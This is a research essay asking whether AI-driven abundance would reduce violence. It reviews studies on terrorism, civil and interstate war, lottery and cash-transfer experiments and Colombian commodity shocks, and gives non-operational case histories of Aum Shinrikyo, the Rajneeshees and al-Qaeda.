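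Their reasons also differ from those of recruits in poorer countries. Among people who joined violent groups in sub-Saharan Africa, 71 percent named abuses by the state's security forces as the tipping point, and a quarter mentioned a complete lack of jobs. Among young people in the West, the institute considers alienation and isolation the main factors. It estimates that 87 percent of radicalized minors had a history of neglect or psychological abuse. Abundance might ease the strain on some troubled families and, if it brought jobs, might remove the complaint about unemployment. It would not necessarily stop abuses by security forces, which can happen in rich countries too.

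### School shootings in the United States

Economic conditions may matter more for some violence that has no political aim. In *Economic insecurity and the rise in gun violence at US schools*, Pah, Hagan and colleagues (2017) merged six incomplete lists of shootings at American schools and universities. Three people checked each event, and it counted only if someone fired a gun on school grounds and the incident involved students or staff. This left 381 shootings from 1990 to 2013.

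Shootings were more frequent in the early 1990s and again from 2007 to 2013, both times of high unemployment. To compare places with different job markets, Pah and colleagues put unemployment on a scale from 0, the lowest level in the period, to 1, the highest. Nationally, it averaged 0.43 in months with at least two shootings and 0.35 in other months. In the six cities with the most shootings, it averaged 0.51 in months with a shooting and 0.41 in other months. Home foreclosures and low consumer confidence were also associated with more shootings, especially at universities and colleges, but changes in gun ownership didn't match the pattern of shootings.

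Pah and colleagues think that young people become more violent when they stop believing that education will lead to a job. If so, the cause is disappointment, and a very rich society could still disappoint its students. Something else could instead have increased shootings in both periods, and with only two periods, a coincidence is quite possible. The regional and city figures make a coincidence less likely, but local job markets mostly rise and fall with the national one. Pappa, Lagerborg and Ravn (2018) questioned the link in the same journal, in *Does economic insecurity really impact on gun violence at US schools?*

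The shooters also typically meant to harm one or two particular people, not to kill many. The average number of deaths was one, and only 6.3 percent of the shootings, or about 24, killed three or more people. The study gives some reason to expect fewer shootings when young people have better prospects, but it can't show whether the rare massacres would become less common.

### Civil wars

Research on civil war gives much stronger support to the idea that prosperity brings peace. Abadie contrasts his results with those of the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, who found that economic conditions predict civil wars well and political conditions add little. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin estimated in 2003 that a country with $1,000 less income per person had 41 percent higher odds of a civil war starting in any given year.

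War also makes countries poor, so these comparisons could exaggerate the effect of income. In 2004, Edward Miguel and two colleagues addressed this problem by studying rainfall in African countries, because drought reduces farm incomes whether or not a rebellion is coming. They found that conflict became more likely after dry years. Fighting in Colombia similarly increased when coffee prices fell.

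Preventing civil wars would prevent much terrorism, since nearly all deaths from terrorism occur in countries affected by conflict. This may be the main way growth protects people from political violence. However, Fearon and Laitin think low income matters mainly because poor governments have weak armies, few police and bad roads, which makes rebellion easier. On this view, growth prevents civil war by strengthening the state, so cheap goods that reached households but left the state weak would do less, and some people who wanted to rebel would still want to.

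### The capitalist peace

Wars between states seem closest to what Hassabis has in mind when he predicts less conflict over resources. The main evidence comes from Erik Gartzke's 2007 article *The Capitalist Peace*. Gartzke studied pairs of countries between 1950 and 1992 and found that economic development, open financial markets and similar foreign-policy interests made them less likely to threaten or fight each other. Many scholars had credited democracy with the peace among rich countries, but it had no clear effect of its own once he included these factors.

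Gartzke's reasons make sense for a world with abundant AI. One, which Bostrom also cites, is that conquest is less profitable in modern economies. An army can seize a mine and run it, but it would struggle to seize a software industry whose engineers can leave. Another is that financial markets give governments a way to show rivals they are serious without fighting, by persisting with threats that drive investors away.

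He also found that development made neighbours less likely to fight but gave countries the means to fight far from home. Two conflicts that began in February 2026 fit this pattern. Pakistan went to war with neighbouring Afghanistan, and the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran. Neither case proves the theory, but the second shows that rich countries still start wars.

Other researchers have disputed parts of Gartzke's analysis. In 2011 Allan Dafoe re-examined the data and concluded that democracy was still associated with peace after he corrected problems in the statistical model. If he is right, wealth may contribute to peace without being a substitute for democracy. The record of rich countries at peace is also short. In 1914 the world's most industrialized countries, which traded heavily with one another, began a war that killed millions.

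### Why countries fight when a deal would be better

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why countries ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides value. Scarcity alone doesn't explain this, because two countries that want the same thing can divide it according to their strength and avoid the losses of fighting.

Suppose two countries dispute an oil province worth $100 billion, and war would cost each of them $10 billion. If both believe that country A has a 60 percent chance of winning, war is worth $50 billion to A (60 minus 10) and $30 billion to B (40 minus 10). Any division that gives A between $50 billion and $70 billion leaves both better off than war would.

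Now suppose each side is more confident of winning. A believes it has a 75 percent chance, and B believes A has only a 45 percent chance. A will accept no less than $65 billion, and B will offer no more than $55 billion, so no deal is possible. They could compare what they know about their armies, but each has a reason to bluff, so neither can trust what the other says.

Abundance would help in this example if it made oil less valuable. If cheap fusion power cut the province's value to $50 billion and war cost as much as before, A would accept $27.5 billion and B would offer up to $32.5 billion, so they could settle despite still disagreeing about who would win. If abundance instead multiplied both the value of the prize and the cost of war by ten, they still couldn't agree on a deal. Cheap energy also wouldn't reduce the value of the prize if they were competing for a holy city or for leadership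 of the region.

Fearon's second explanation is that countries can't always trust promises about the future. Suppose both countries again agree that A has a 60 percent chance of winning, but B is growing so quickly that in ten years A's chance will be only 20 percent. B can offer A a fair share today, but nothing will stop B from demanding more once it is stronger. A might then have to accept as little as $10 billion (20 minus 10), while fighting now is worth $50 billion to A. A may attack to avoid becoming weak, even though both countries would prefer a lasting deal.

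The transition to abundance could therefore be more dangerous than abundance itself. If AI enriched one great power several years before its rivals, and also improved its weapons, those rivals could face A's choice. Drexler's argument that everyone gains from sharing a thousandfold increase in wealth is strong only if each side expects the other to keep sharing after the balance of power changes.

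Fearon gave less weight to a third explanation for war, that some disputed things can't be divided. Usually one side can take the thing and pay the other compensation. Ginges and Atran's experiments suggest that this can fail for sacred places, because some people treat an offer of money as an insult.

### Nuclear and biological weapons programmes

Countries can fight wars without weapons of mass destruction, and can build such weapons in peacetime. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way tested what led countries to seek nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. They distinguished between seriously exploring the option, trying to build a bomb and acquiring one.

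Singh and Way found that economic growth made a government more likely to pursue nuclear weapons in poorer countries but less likely in rich ones. They also found that governments were more inclined to seek the bomb if they had a long-standing rival or were often in military disputes, and less inclined if a great power had promised to defend them or their economies were open to trade.

The curve resembles the one for terrorism, and ability may again explain the upward part. A very poor country can rarely afford reactors and physicists, but a determined government can build a bomb on a low national income by neglecting other needs. China tested its first bomb in 1964, a few years after a famine that killed tens of millions. Pakistan and North Korea were also poor when they first tested theirs. Material abundance would remove one drawback of a weapons programme, because a government could pay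 for a bomb without making its people go hungry.

Some rich countries, such as Japan and Germany, could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to. Both depend on American protection, so their restraint may owe as much to this as to their wealth. Israel has had nuclear weapons for decades and kept them as it grew rich. The United States, Britain and France have also kept theirs. Few countries have seriously tried to build nuclear weapons, so it is hard to separate the effect of income from the effects of having enemies and allies.

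The largest biological weapons programmes also belonged to industrial states. Japan's army experimented on prisoners and spread disease in China during the 1930s and 1940s. The United States ran a large programme until President Richard Nixon ended it in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. These governments ran their programmes because they feared rivals or wanted to dominate them, not because their populations lacked goods. Their laboratories and factories made the programmes possible.

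Many equally industrial countries either never built such weapons or gave them up, so wealth did not make the programmes inevitable. American officials doubted that the weapons were useful when the country already had nuclear ones. Treaties and inspections affect that kind of calculation more directly than living standards do.

### States compared with small groups

Abundance seems more likely to reduce misuse by states than by small groups, mainly because it could make territory and raw materials less worth fighting for. Governments also have cities and industries to lose, and their leaders usually want to survive. They are therefore more like the people in Becker's model, who give up a crime when they have more to lose by it, than a suicide bomber is. Research on civil war and on disputes between neighbouring countries supports this expectation, at least for the range of incomes countries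 have had so far.

For small groups, the country studies support the narrower hope that growth could reduce the number of organized militants by preventing civil wars and helping governments keep order. Growth has done less to stop lone attackers in rich countries, and their motives are hard to connect with national income. Deaths from terrorism might fall sharply without affecting most lone attackers, because most deaths occur in insurgencies far from where these attackers live.

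Abundance does less to discourage states from building weapons than from fighting over resources. A government that no longer cares about its neighbour's oil may still fear its weapons research. If abundance makes research cheaper for both, each has more reason to suspect the other of a secret programme and more money to start its own.

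## Experiments and windfalls: what happens to violence when people receive money or work

Researchers can better isolate the effect of money when chance decides who gets it, as in a lottery or a randomized trial. Comparing countries can't isolate this effect, because countries that differ in income also differ in many other ways.

These studies measure convictions, thefts, contacts with recruiters and opinions about armed groups. None measures attempts at mass killing, which are too rare for any trial to detect. The studies can still test whether money makes people less violent in general, and the argument for abundance would be stronger if it did.

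### Lottery winners in Sweden and the United States

The cleanest test of unearned income is the lottery study by Cesarini and colleagues, which detected no effect of wealth on crime. In Sweden, they linked data from four lotteries to the national register of convictions. People who buy more tickets win more often, so the researchers compared only players with the same chance of winning. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with up to 100 non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets that month. The sample included about 281,000 people, and the main analysis covered the seven years after each draw. The researchers published their plan for the Swedish analysis before linking the lottery and conviction records, which left them little room to choose a convenient result.

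American tax records list prizes of $600 or more but not how many tickets the winners bought. Cesarini and colleagues therefore compared winners of large and small prizes between 2011 and 2014, then subtracted the same difference among people who would not win until 2019 to 2022. If big winners already differed from small winners before winning, that difference would also appear in the later group. In this part of the study, they counted state and federal prison terms among nearly 1.2 million winners.

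| | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome within seven years | Any conviction | A prison term |
| Share of the sample with that outcome | 3.77% | 1.15% |
| Change for each $100,000 won, in percentage points | +0.19 | +0.04 |
| Largest fall compatible with the data | -0.11 | -0.07 |
| Change if winnings raise income by 10 percent | +0.15 | +0.03 |
| Largest fall compatible with the data | -0.08 | -0.04 |
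| Existing gap between people whose incomes differ by 10 percent | -0.30 to -0.39 | -0.09 to -0.10 |

In a Swedish sample, about 377 of every 10,000 people were convicted of a crime within seven years. Winning $100,000 increased that number by an estimated 19, which could be due to chance. The largest decrease within the 95 percent confidence interval is 11, less than 3 percent of the 377.

Poor people do commit far more crime. American men in the lowest tenth of incomes are 60 times as likely to go to prison over a five-year period as men in the highest tenth, and in Sweden the ratio is 20. To compare their results with this gap, Cesarini and colleagues treated each prize as extra income spread over 20 years. If lack of money caused the gap, winners whose income rose by 10 percent should offend about as rarely as people who already had 10 percent more, but they don't in either country. An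 earlier version of the study, using only the Swedish data, ruled out effects as small as one fifth of the gap. Most of the gap must therefore have other causes, such as traits or troubles that make people both poorer and more likely to offend.

The estimated effect on violent crime alone is close to zero, but this evidence is weaker because few people in the sample had a violent conviction. The margin of error is wide enough that $100,000 could reduce such convictions by about a fifth. Winners with low incomes or a high risk of offending responded no better than others. In Sweden, the poorest tenth had more convictions after winning more, but the researchers examined so many subgroups that this could easily be a coincidence.

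*Why Do Poor People Commit More Crime?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the Swedish results very credible but raises the concern that most of the prizes were too small. Most were, but more than 2,100 exceeded $100,000, and the largest prizes did no more to reduce crime than the others. Even a $1 million prize provides only about $60,000 a year for 20 years, which is a comfortable income but far less than forecasters of abundance describe.

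A lottery prize might reduce violence more than general abundance would, because it makes the winner richer than their neighbours as well as richer than before, and so should ease relative deprivation and envy more than a rise in everybody's income. But a prize doesn't change the winner's friends, town or police force, and general growth might prevent violence by changing those.

The study also can't show how money affects people who want to kill on a mass scale. Such people are so rare that the winners probably included none, since only about 9,700 of the prizes in the two countries exceeded $100,000.

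### The winners' children and politics

Cesarini and colleagues also followed the winners' children and again found no clear effect on crime, even though money might be expected to matter more in childhood, before people's habits and loyalties have formed. Among about 5.1 million American children, the estimated effect of $100,000 in parental winnings on the risk of prison by age 25 was +0.02 percentage points, compared with an average risk of 1.27 percent. The data rule out a fall of more than 0.06 points.

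The Swedish results are less precise and include one hint in favour of abundance. Violent convictions among winners' children fell by 0.38 percentage points, or about 13 percent, for each $100,000 won. This could be chance, especially as the researchers tested five types of crime, and a difference this large was not unusual once they corrected for that. It is still the result in the study most worth repeating with a larger sample, because a safer childhood could reduce the number of violent adults even if giving money to adults does not.

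Wealth also seems to have little effect on most political beliefs. The companion study, *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024), analysed a survey of 3,362 Swedish lottery players, who answered between 5 and 22 years after the draw. The invitation did not mention lotteries, so that respondents would not have their winnings in mind. Opposition to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance was 0.044 standard deviations higher for each $100,000 won. The researchers found no significant change in views on redistribution, in moral values or in where people placed themselves between left and right. Further tests detected no effect on attitudes to immigration, globalization or the environment.

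The winners' opinions changed on issues that affected their own finances and otherwise stayed much the same. If that holds for people with extreme views, making them rich would not by itself moderate them. But the survey had no questions about political violence, and few Swedes who buy scratch cards are likely to be extremists.

### Benefits that did reduce crime

Other studies have found that money reduces crime, mostly among people much poorer than the average lottery player. One of the strongest results comes from *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?* (Deshpande and Mueller-Smith, 2022), which used a welfare reform that took effect on 22 August 1996 to study disabled young Americans who lost their benefits. Officials reviewed nearly all recipients who turned 18 after that date and ended benefits for many of them, but let nearly everyone who had turned 18 earlier continue without a review. People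 born a few weeks apart therefore had very different chances of losing almost $10,000 a year.

Over the next two decades, losing the benefit raised the average number of criminal charges per person from 2.04 to 2.50. Charges for offences that bring in money, such as theft, fraud and drug dealing, rose by 60 percent, and other charges by 10 percent. The chance of being in prison in any given year rose from 4.7 to 7.6 percent. Violent crime increased very little, according to the researchers' summary for LSE (2022). The young people were replacing lost income, as Becker's theory predicts.

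The effect on crime lasted even after many who had kept their benefits at 18 had lost them too. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith conclude that losing money at the start of adulthood caused the lasting increase in crime, perhaps because a first conviction made legal work harder to find. A transition to AI that left young people without an income for several years could therefore raise crime long after abundance arrived.

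These results imply that a 10 percent higher income cuts the risk of prison by about 13 percent, but the American lottery data rule out a reduction of more than about 4 percent. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that the rules of the benefit explain the difference. Recipients can lose the benefit if they spend more than a year in prison, which gives them a reason to stay out of trouble, whereas lottery winners keep their prize whatever they do. That explanation fits the opportunity-cost model. The young people in the American study were also losing income they depended on, which may have a larger effect than gaining a windfall.

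In a 2017–2018 experiment, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month without requiring them to look for work, while about 173,000 others stayed on ordinary benefits. Aaltonen, Kaila and Nix compared the two groups' police and court records in *The Impacts of Guaranteed Basic Income on Crime Perpetration and Victimization* (2025). About 20 percent of those on ordinary benefits were suspected of a crime during the two years. The rate was half a percentage point higher among those with a basic income, a difference that could easily be chance, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about 5 percent. Violent crime did not change noticeably either.

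The basic income was roughly equal to the benefit it replaced, so for people who did not find work the main change was less paperwork. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a large increase in income, but it is evidence against the fear that people would commit more crime if the state paid them without making them look for work. Authorities stopped paying recipients who went to prison, so recipients still had a financial reason to avoid prison.

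Ludwig and Schnepel (2024) reviewed American trials and natural experiments in *Does Nothing Stop a Bullet Like a Job?* and concluded that jobs and income support reduce property crime but have little systematic effect on violent crime. They argue that most violence is not about money. In 20 years of FBI records, 77 percent of murders were "expressive", meaning that the killer's main aim was to hurt the victim, often in an argument that escalated.

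Mass killers usually plan their attacks, so violence from a sudden loss of temper is a poor model for theirs. But like people who lose their temper, they want something other than money, so Ludwig and Schnepel's conclusion is more relevant to them than the studies of theft.

Ludwig and Schnepel find that money does reduce violence when it gets people out of dangerous situations, for instance by keeping them from becoming homeless or helping them leave a violent partner. Public health insurance, which pays for mental health treatment, also reduces violence, and so does education. Summer jobs reduce violent crime among teenagers, but the teenagers who gain most financially are not the ones whose violence falls most. An abundant society could afford all of these, and they seem to reduce violence better than cash does.

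### Former fighters and street criminals in Liberia

Rich countries have police and courts that already deter most people from violence. When years of civil war ended in 2003, Liberia had thousands of men with fighting experience and little legal work. Blattman and Annan (2016), in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, studied 1,123 high-risk men, many of them former fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A charity offered a random half of the men several months of agricultural training and counselling, then tools and supplies to start farming.

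Fourteen months after the programme ended, men who had taken up the offer were farming more, earning somewhat more and spending about a fifth less time on illegal work, though most still did some. During the study, war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, and recruiters came looking for mercenaries. In Blattman and Annan's 2014 draft, men in the programme were 24 percent less engaged with these recruiters than men outside it.

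Because of a supply problem, some men did not get their tools and were expecting a cash payment later instead. These men, who would lose the payment if they left, cut back most on illegal work and contact with recruiters. Training without tools or money seemed to have little effect.

This is some of the best evidence that better work makes people less willing to fight, and it supports the opportunity-cost model. But mercenaries fight for pay, so they should respond to a better offer more readily than people who fight for a cause.

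*Reducing Crime and Violence* (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan, 2017) describes an experiment in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, that tested money separately from efforts to change how men thought. The researchers recruited 999 men involved in crime and violence, aged 25 on average. They offered half of them, chosen by public draw, eight weeks of group therapy led mostly by former fighters and criminals. In therapy, the men practised controlling anger, planning ahead and dealing with threats. They also learned to see themselves as ordinary members of society, and to dress and behave accordingly. The researchers then held a second draw and gave some of the 999 men $200, about three months' earnings, to spend as they liked.

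*Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) followed up most of the men about a decade later. The table compares each group with men who received neither therapy nor the $200. The outcome is an index of antisocial behaviour with seven components, including stealing, selling drugs, fighting and carrying a weapon. A value of -0.25 means that antisocial behaviour was a quarter of a standard deviation lower, and an asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

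| | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 only | -0.08* | +0.13* | -0.08* |
| Therapy only | -0.25 | -0.08* | -0.20 |
| Therapy and $200 | -0.31 | -0.25 | -0.25 |

Cash alone had no clear effect on the men's behaviour at any point. It greatly improved their economic situation for a month or so, mostly through small trading businesses, but even then they behaved hardly better than men who got nothing. Within a year most of the businesses had failed because of theft, seizure by the authorities, illness or bad weather.

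A year later, the men who received both therapy and cash were committing 40 percent fewer thefts and robberies than the men who received neither, and were 44 percent less likely to sell drugs. By then they were no richer than the others, so higher income can't explain the difference. Blattman and colleagues think the cash gave the men time to practise their new way of life, since they could afford food, decent clothes and a place to sleep without going back to crime.

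The therapy-only result after ten years is less certain, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. It is also surprising, because almost all of the 30 scholars the researchers asked for predictions had expected no effect. The men reported their own behaviour, and those who had received therapy may have been more inclined to give the approved answer. But the men who had been most violent at the start improved the most.

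If these results apply to other violent people, abundance would help most when combined with efforts to change how those people see themselves. This fits Kruglanski's theory that people need a respected role, since the therapy offered the men one. Cheap goods would make such programmes easier to pay for, but the therapy already cost only $189 per man, and people whom violent men trust may be scarcer than money.

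### Aid and support for insurgents

A similar experiment by Jason Lyall, Yang-Yang Zhou and Kosuke Imai, published in 2020, involved 2,597 young people in wartime Kandahar, the southern Afghan city where the Taliban began. Some received vocational training, some a single payment of $75, some both and some neither. The researchers then measured their support for the government and for the Taliban.

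Training alone improved livelihoods but had little effect on which side people supported. Cash alone raised incomes only briefly. Recipients' support for the government jumped when the money arrived but soon fell back, and they ended up somewhat more favourable to the Taliban than before. People who received both training and cash became more supportive of the government for at least eight months. Better livelihoods were therefore not enough to change people's loyalties, and the brief gain from cash may have left some recipients disappointed, as Gurr's theory would predict. The study measured only opinions.

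Larger and more regular payments did reduce violence in the Philippines. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston (2016) studied a trial in 130 villages in which the government paid poor families who sent their children to school and took them for health checks. Half the villages, chosen at random, received the payments first. Over the first nine months they had substantially fewer conflict incidents than the villages still waiting, and insurgents had less influence in them. Because the trial compared whole villages, it can't show whether any insurgent changed his mind, but it does capture effects that a study of individuals would miss, such as neighbours giving the army more information. That makes it a closer test of general abundance than a lottery.

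The same three researchers had earlier found that aid could also increase violence. In a 2014 study of a different Philippine programme, which paid for village projects such as roads and wells, they compared municipalities just poor enough to qualify with those just too well off. Those that qualified suffered more deaths and injuries, mostly because insurgents attacked while officials were still preparing the projects. The insurgents apparently feared that a successful project would cost them support, and the projects were easier to sabotage than payments made directly to families.

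In a 2011 study of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines, Eli Berman and three colleagues found that districts with more unemployment had fewer attacks on government and allied forces, the opposite of what we would expect if unemployment drove people to rebel. Unemployment had no clear relation to attacks that killed civilians.

This result doesn't mean that unemployment makes people peaceful. Checkpoints and road closures can stop insurgents while also putting people out of work, and an army can buy information about insurgents for less where people are poor. Either could hide a tendency for unemployment to make people more willing to fight. But the result shows that creating jobs can't be relied on to reduce attacks during an insurgency.

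### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia offers the clearest evidence that the effect of wealth on violence depends on where the wealth comes from. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) studied nearly 1,000 municipalities there from 1988 to 2005, when left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government were at war. World coffee and oil prices changed mostly for reasons unrelated to the fighting, so Dube and Vargas could see how violence responded in places that produced a lot of coffee or oil. Violence rose when coffee prices fell and when oil prices rose, as Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model predicts.

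The price of coffee fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. Dube and Vargas estimate that the fall led to 18 percent more guerrilla attacks and 31 percent more paramilitary attacks in the average coffee-growing municipality than in places without coffee. Oil prices rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, which led to about 14 percent more paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality.

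When the price of coffee fell, rural workers lost wages and hours, and joining an armed group became more attractive. Oil brings local governments large revenues, so when its price rose, armed groups had more to steal. They kidnapped more politicians, presumably to get that money.

### AI wealth compared with wages and oil

Nobody has measured how wealth from AI affects armed conflict, so any comparison with coffee or oil is an inference. AI would resemble a coffee boom if it raised most people's wages, and an oil boom if it produced great wealth with few workers. Data centres already employ few people relative to the value they produce, and automation could spread this pattern to much of the economy.

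Oil wealth also attracts armed groups because they can reach it. They can tap a pipeline or threaten the mayor who receives the royalties. A militia that captured a data centre would struggle to run it, although it could demand a ransom from the owners or steal the chips. The government would be a more tempting target, because it would tax AI companies and decide who received the money. Conflict over AI wealth might therefore involve coups and corruption more often than raids.

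Some of the gains from AI would be harder to seize. If AI makes food, medicine and energy cheaper, people benefit whenever they buy them, and there is no central fund to fight over. Abundance that comes through low prices should therefore cause less fighting than abundance that depends on state payments, provided people still have some income to spend.

Oil money does not cause violence everywhere. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend, one of the closest existing models for a payment funded by AI. According to Aaltonen and colleagues, one study found that these payments reduced property crime but increased disorderly conduct, and another found that they reduced child abuse. Alaska has working courts and no guerrillas, whereas the Colombian state did not control much of its countryside. AI wealth would probably be safest in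 places with strong institutions and most dangerous in the weak states where most deaths from terrorism now occur. But the armed groups that fight over such wealth want it to keep flowing, so they have little reason to destroy the society that produces it.

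## Case histories: people and groups that tried to kill on a mass scale

Attempts at mass murder are too rare for controlled trials, so researchers study them one at a time. The cases closest to catastrophic misuse include the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. They also include the American anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins and the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber. Only Aum and al-Qaeda clearly wanted to kill on a huge scale. Rajneesh's followers meant to make people ill, and Ivins may have wanted to cause fear more than death.

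Most of the people and groups that tried to kill on a mass scale already had money or had given up a good chance of earning it. A shortage of skill, time or sound judgement usually limited the number of deaths.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The most detailed study of the group's weapons programmes reports 13 deaths and about 6,000 people treated in hospital (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012, Japanese edition, *オウム真理教*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 deaths, and Amodei gives 14. The count has risen because officials later recognized another victim and because a woman whom the attack had left with severe brain damage died in 2020.

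Aum Shinrikyo was rich. In 1995, the staff of a US Senate subcommittee said it had more than $1 billion in assets and 40,000 to 60,000 members, most of them in Russia. Their statement is reprinted in Ephesians511 Blog's *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult* (2013). Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, mentions only hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Members who became monks or nuns gave the group everything they owned, and new members could pay thousands of dollars to drink a vial of the leader's blood.

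Danzig and colleagues describe the six leaders most involved in the weapons work, all of whom had been to university. Hideo Murai had studied physics and worked in research at Kobe Steel. Fumihiro Joyu left Japan's space agency after a month to become a monk. Kiyohide Hayakawa turned down a job at a well-known Tokyo company to keep running Aum's Osaka branch. Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had done postgraduate research at Kyoto University's virus research centre. Shoko Asahara, Aum's founder, led the group throughout, although Amodei's essay calls Endo its leader. These people gave up good career prospects for Aum, which in Becker's terms is a high opportunity cost.

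In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek writes that Aum attracted people stifled by a lack of purpose and spirituality, and that some of its earliest members were capable office workers who felt trapped in clerical jobs. Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, adds that many members were young people, often from the professional classes, who disliked Japan's values during its economic boom. The Japan Times' *The doomsday cult of 9 to 5 depression* (2012) still found it a mystery that sane and relatively prosperous people had accepted a doctrine that treated murder as an act of devotion.

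Japan in the late 1980s was one of the richest societies in history, which makes Aum the closest of these cases to a test of abundance. Wealth had not ended the competition for status there. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Sect Uses Pain to Impel Faith* describes a member who had won a physics place at Tokyo University, the most elite in the country, and was so depressed by the pressure to succeed that he considered suicide. Cheaper goods would not have made such places less scarce. But if abundance had made careers matter less, students like him might have been under less pressure, and Aum might have found fewer recruits.

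Asahara preached that a materialistic society without spirituality was bound to perish, and he used the United States as his example, so more abundance would have given him more to condemn.

He came from a poor family, was blind in one eye and nearly blind in the other, and failed his university entrance exams. Classmates at his school for the blind remembered him as a bully who extorted money from them. But by the time he turned to murder, he had run a thriving acupuncture clinic and had thousands of followers. If childhood poverty helped to make him violent, becoming rich as an adult did not undo that effect. A more comfortable childhood might have changed him, but nobody can test that.

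Aum's violence grew in stages. In 1988 a follower drowned during religious training, and the leaders secretly burned his body because a scandal could have harmed their application for legal status as a religion. They killed a friend of the dead man when he tried to leave. Later, in 1989, they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

That same year, Asahara decided to hasten the end of the world instead of waiting for it. He first ran for parliament, reasoning that if he failed to win control of the country, the defeat would be a sign from the gods to go ahead. In February 1990 Aum ran 25 candidates, all of whom lost, and Asahara received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. Bleek considers this defeat the trigger for the attempts at mass killing, which fits Kruglanski's theory that humiliation can lead people to violence. But Asahara had already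 chosen destruction if he lost, so the defeat may better explain when Aum began these attempts than why it wanted to kill.

The campaign cost about $7 million and temporarily endangered the group's finances. One of the lawyer's killers also ran off with $1.5 million. These losses did not stop Aum from beginning its biological programme that spring.

More money would probably not have made the programme succeed either. Danzig and colleagues found that the leaders kept the work within a small circle for secrecy, which cut them off from people with better skills. Asahara's authority made projects easy to start and fund, but it left decisions to people badly placed to make them. The group had great difficulty spreading what it produced. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig on the need for a "hands-on feel" when working with bacteria, which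 Endo, a virologist by training, didn't have.

The police investigated Aum half-heartedly, but even the expectation of a raid disrupted its work. When officers arrested three leaders in the autumn of 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the group dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know existed.

Time might have helped Aum more than money. Accidents and failed attacks did not discourage its members, and Nakagawa told the researchers that the group would have mass-produced sarin within a few years. This case is unusually well documented, but the evidence still has gaps. Nakagawa was speaking from death row about events some 20 years earlier, and the researchers could not interview Endo.

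Bleek estimates that about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, out of roughly 10,000 members in Japan. If prosperity had halved the membership, Asahara would have had less money and free labour, but he could still have found a dozen people willing to kill.

### The Rajneeshees

In 1981 Rajneesh's followers bought a ranch of about 64,000 acres in Oregon and began to build a city there, against the wishes of many neighbours. In September and October 1984, members secretly contaminated food at ten restaurants in the nearby town of The Dalles. In a 1997 medical journal article, Thomas Török and colleagues counted 751 people who fell ill, none of whom died.

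The commune's managers wanted to win control of the county government in that November's election. The poisoning was a trial run for a plan to make so many residents ill on election day that the commune's candidates would win. The managers also brought in several thousand homeless people from other cities to vote.

Ma Anand Sheela, who ran the commune, led the plot with a nurse in charge of its medical services. Their community was rich and educated. Followers had provided Rajneesh with more than 90 Rolls-Royces, and about two thirds of the residents psychologists surveyed had a university degree.

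The harm stayed limited mainly because the plotters wanted to make voters ill rather than kill them. They gave up on the election after officials blocked their new voters from registering. Health officials first blamed restaurant workers for the outbreak. Investigators proved that it was deliberate only a year later, when the commune's leaders had turned on one another.

More wealth would not have given the commune the majority of votes it wanted. The attack also cost very little, so lack of money had not been holding the group back. If land and building permission were plentiful everywhere, the commune might not have quarrelled with the county, but permission depends on neighbours and officials as well as on wealth.

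### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Osama bin Laden, the founder of al-Qaeda, belonged to one of the richest families in Saudi Arabia. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks, he received about $1 million a year from around 1970 to 1994. His deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, was a surgeon from a prominent Egyptian family. They wanted the United States to withdraw its troops from Saudi Arabia and stop supporting Israel, and they wanted Islamic governments to replace the ones they considered corrupt. Being rich did not make bin Laden give up any of these grievances, and his money helped him act on them.

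Al-Qaeda put much less effort into unconventional weapons than Aum did. The journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that had belonged to the group and found a 1999 memo by Zawahiri on it. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept warning how easy they were to make. The group set aside a few thousand dollars to get started. After Aum's repeated failures, Bleek reports, Asahara decided that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

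Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a scientist who had lost his job in Pakistan's nuclear programme because of his militant views. Bergen writes that bin Laden boasted, almost certainly falsely, of having nuclear material. In November 2001 bin Laden claimed in an interview to have chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. In 2003 a militant Saudi cleric gave religious approval for using such weapons against large numbers of American civilians.

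The group had few specialists, and the American invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001 ended its work there. Extra money might have helped it hire people and buy equipment. But the 9/11 Commission estimated that the group spent $400,000 to $500,000 on the September attacks, so it could have afforded a larger weapons programme if its leaders had thought one worthwhile.

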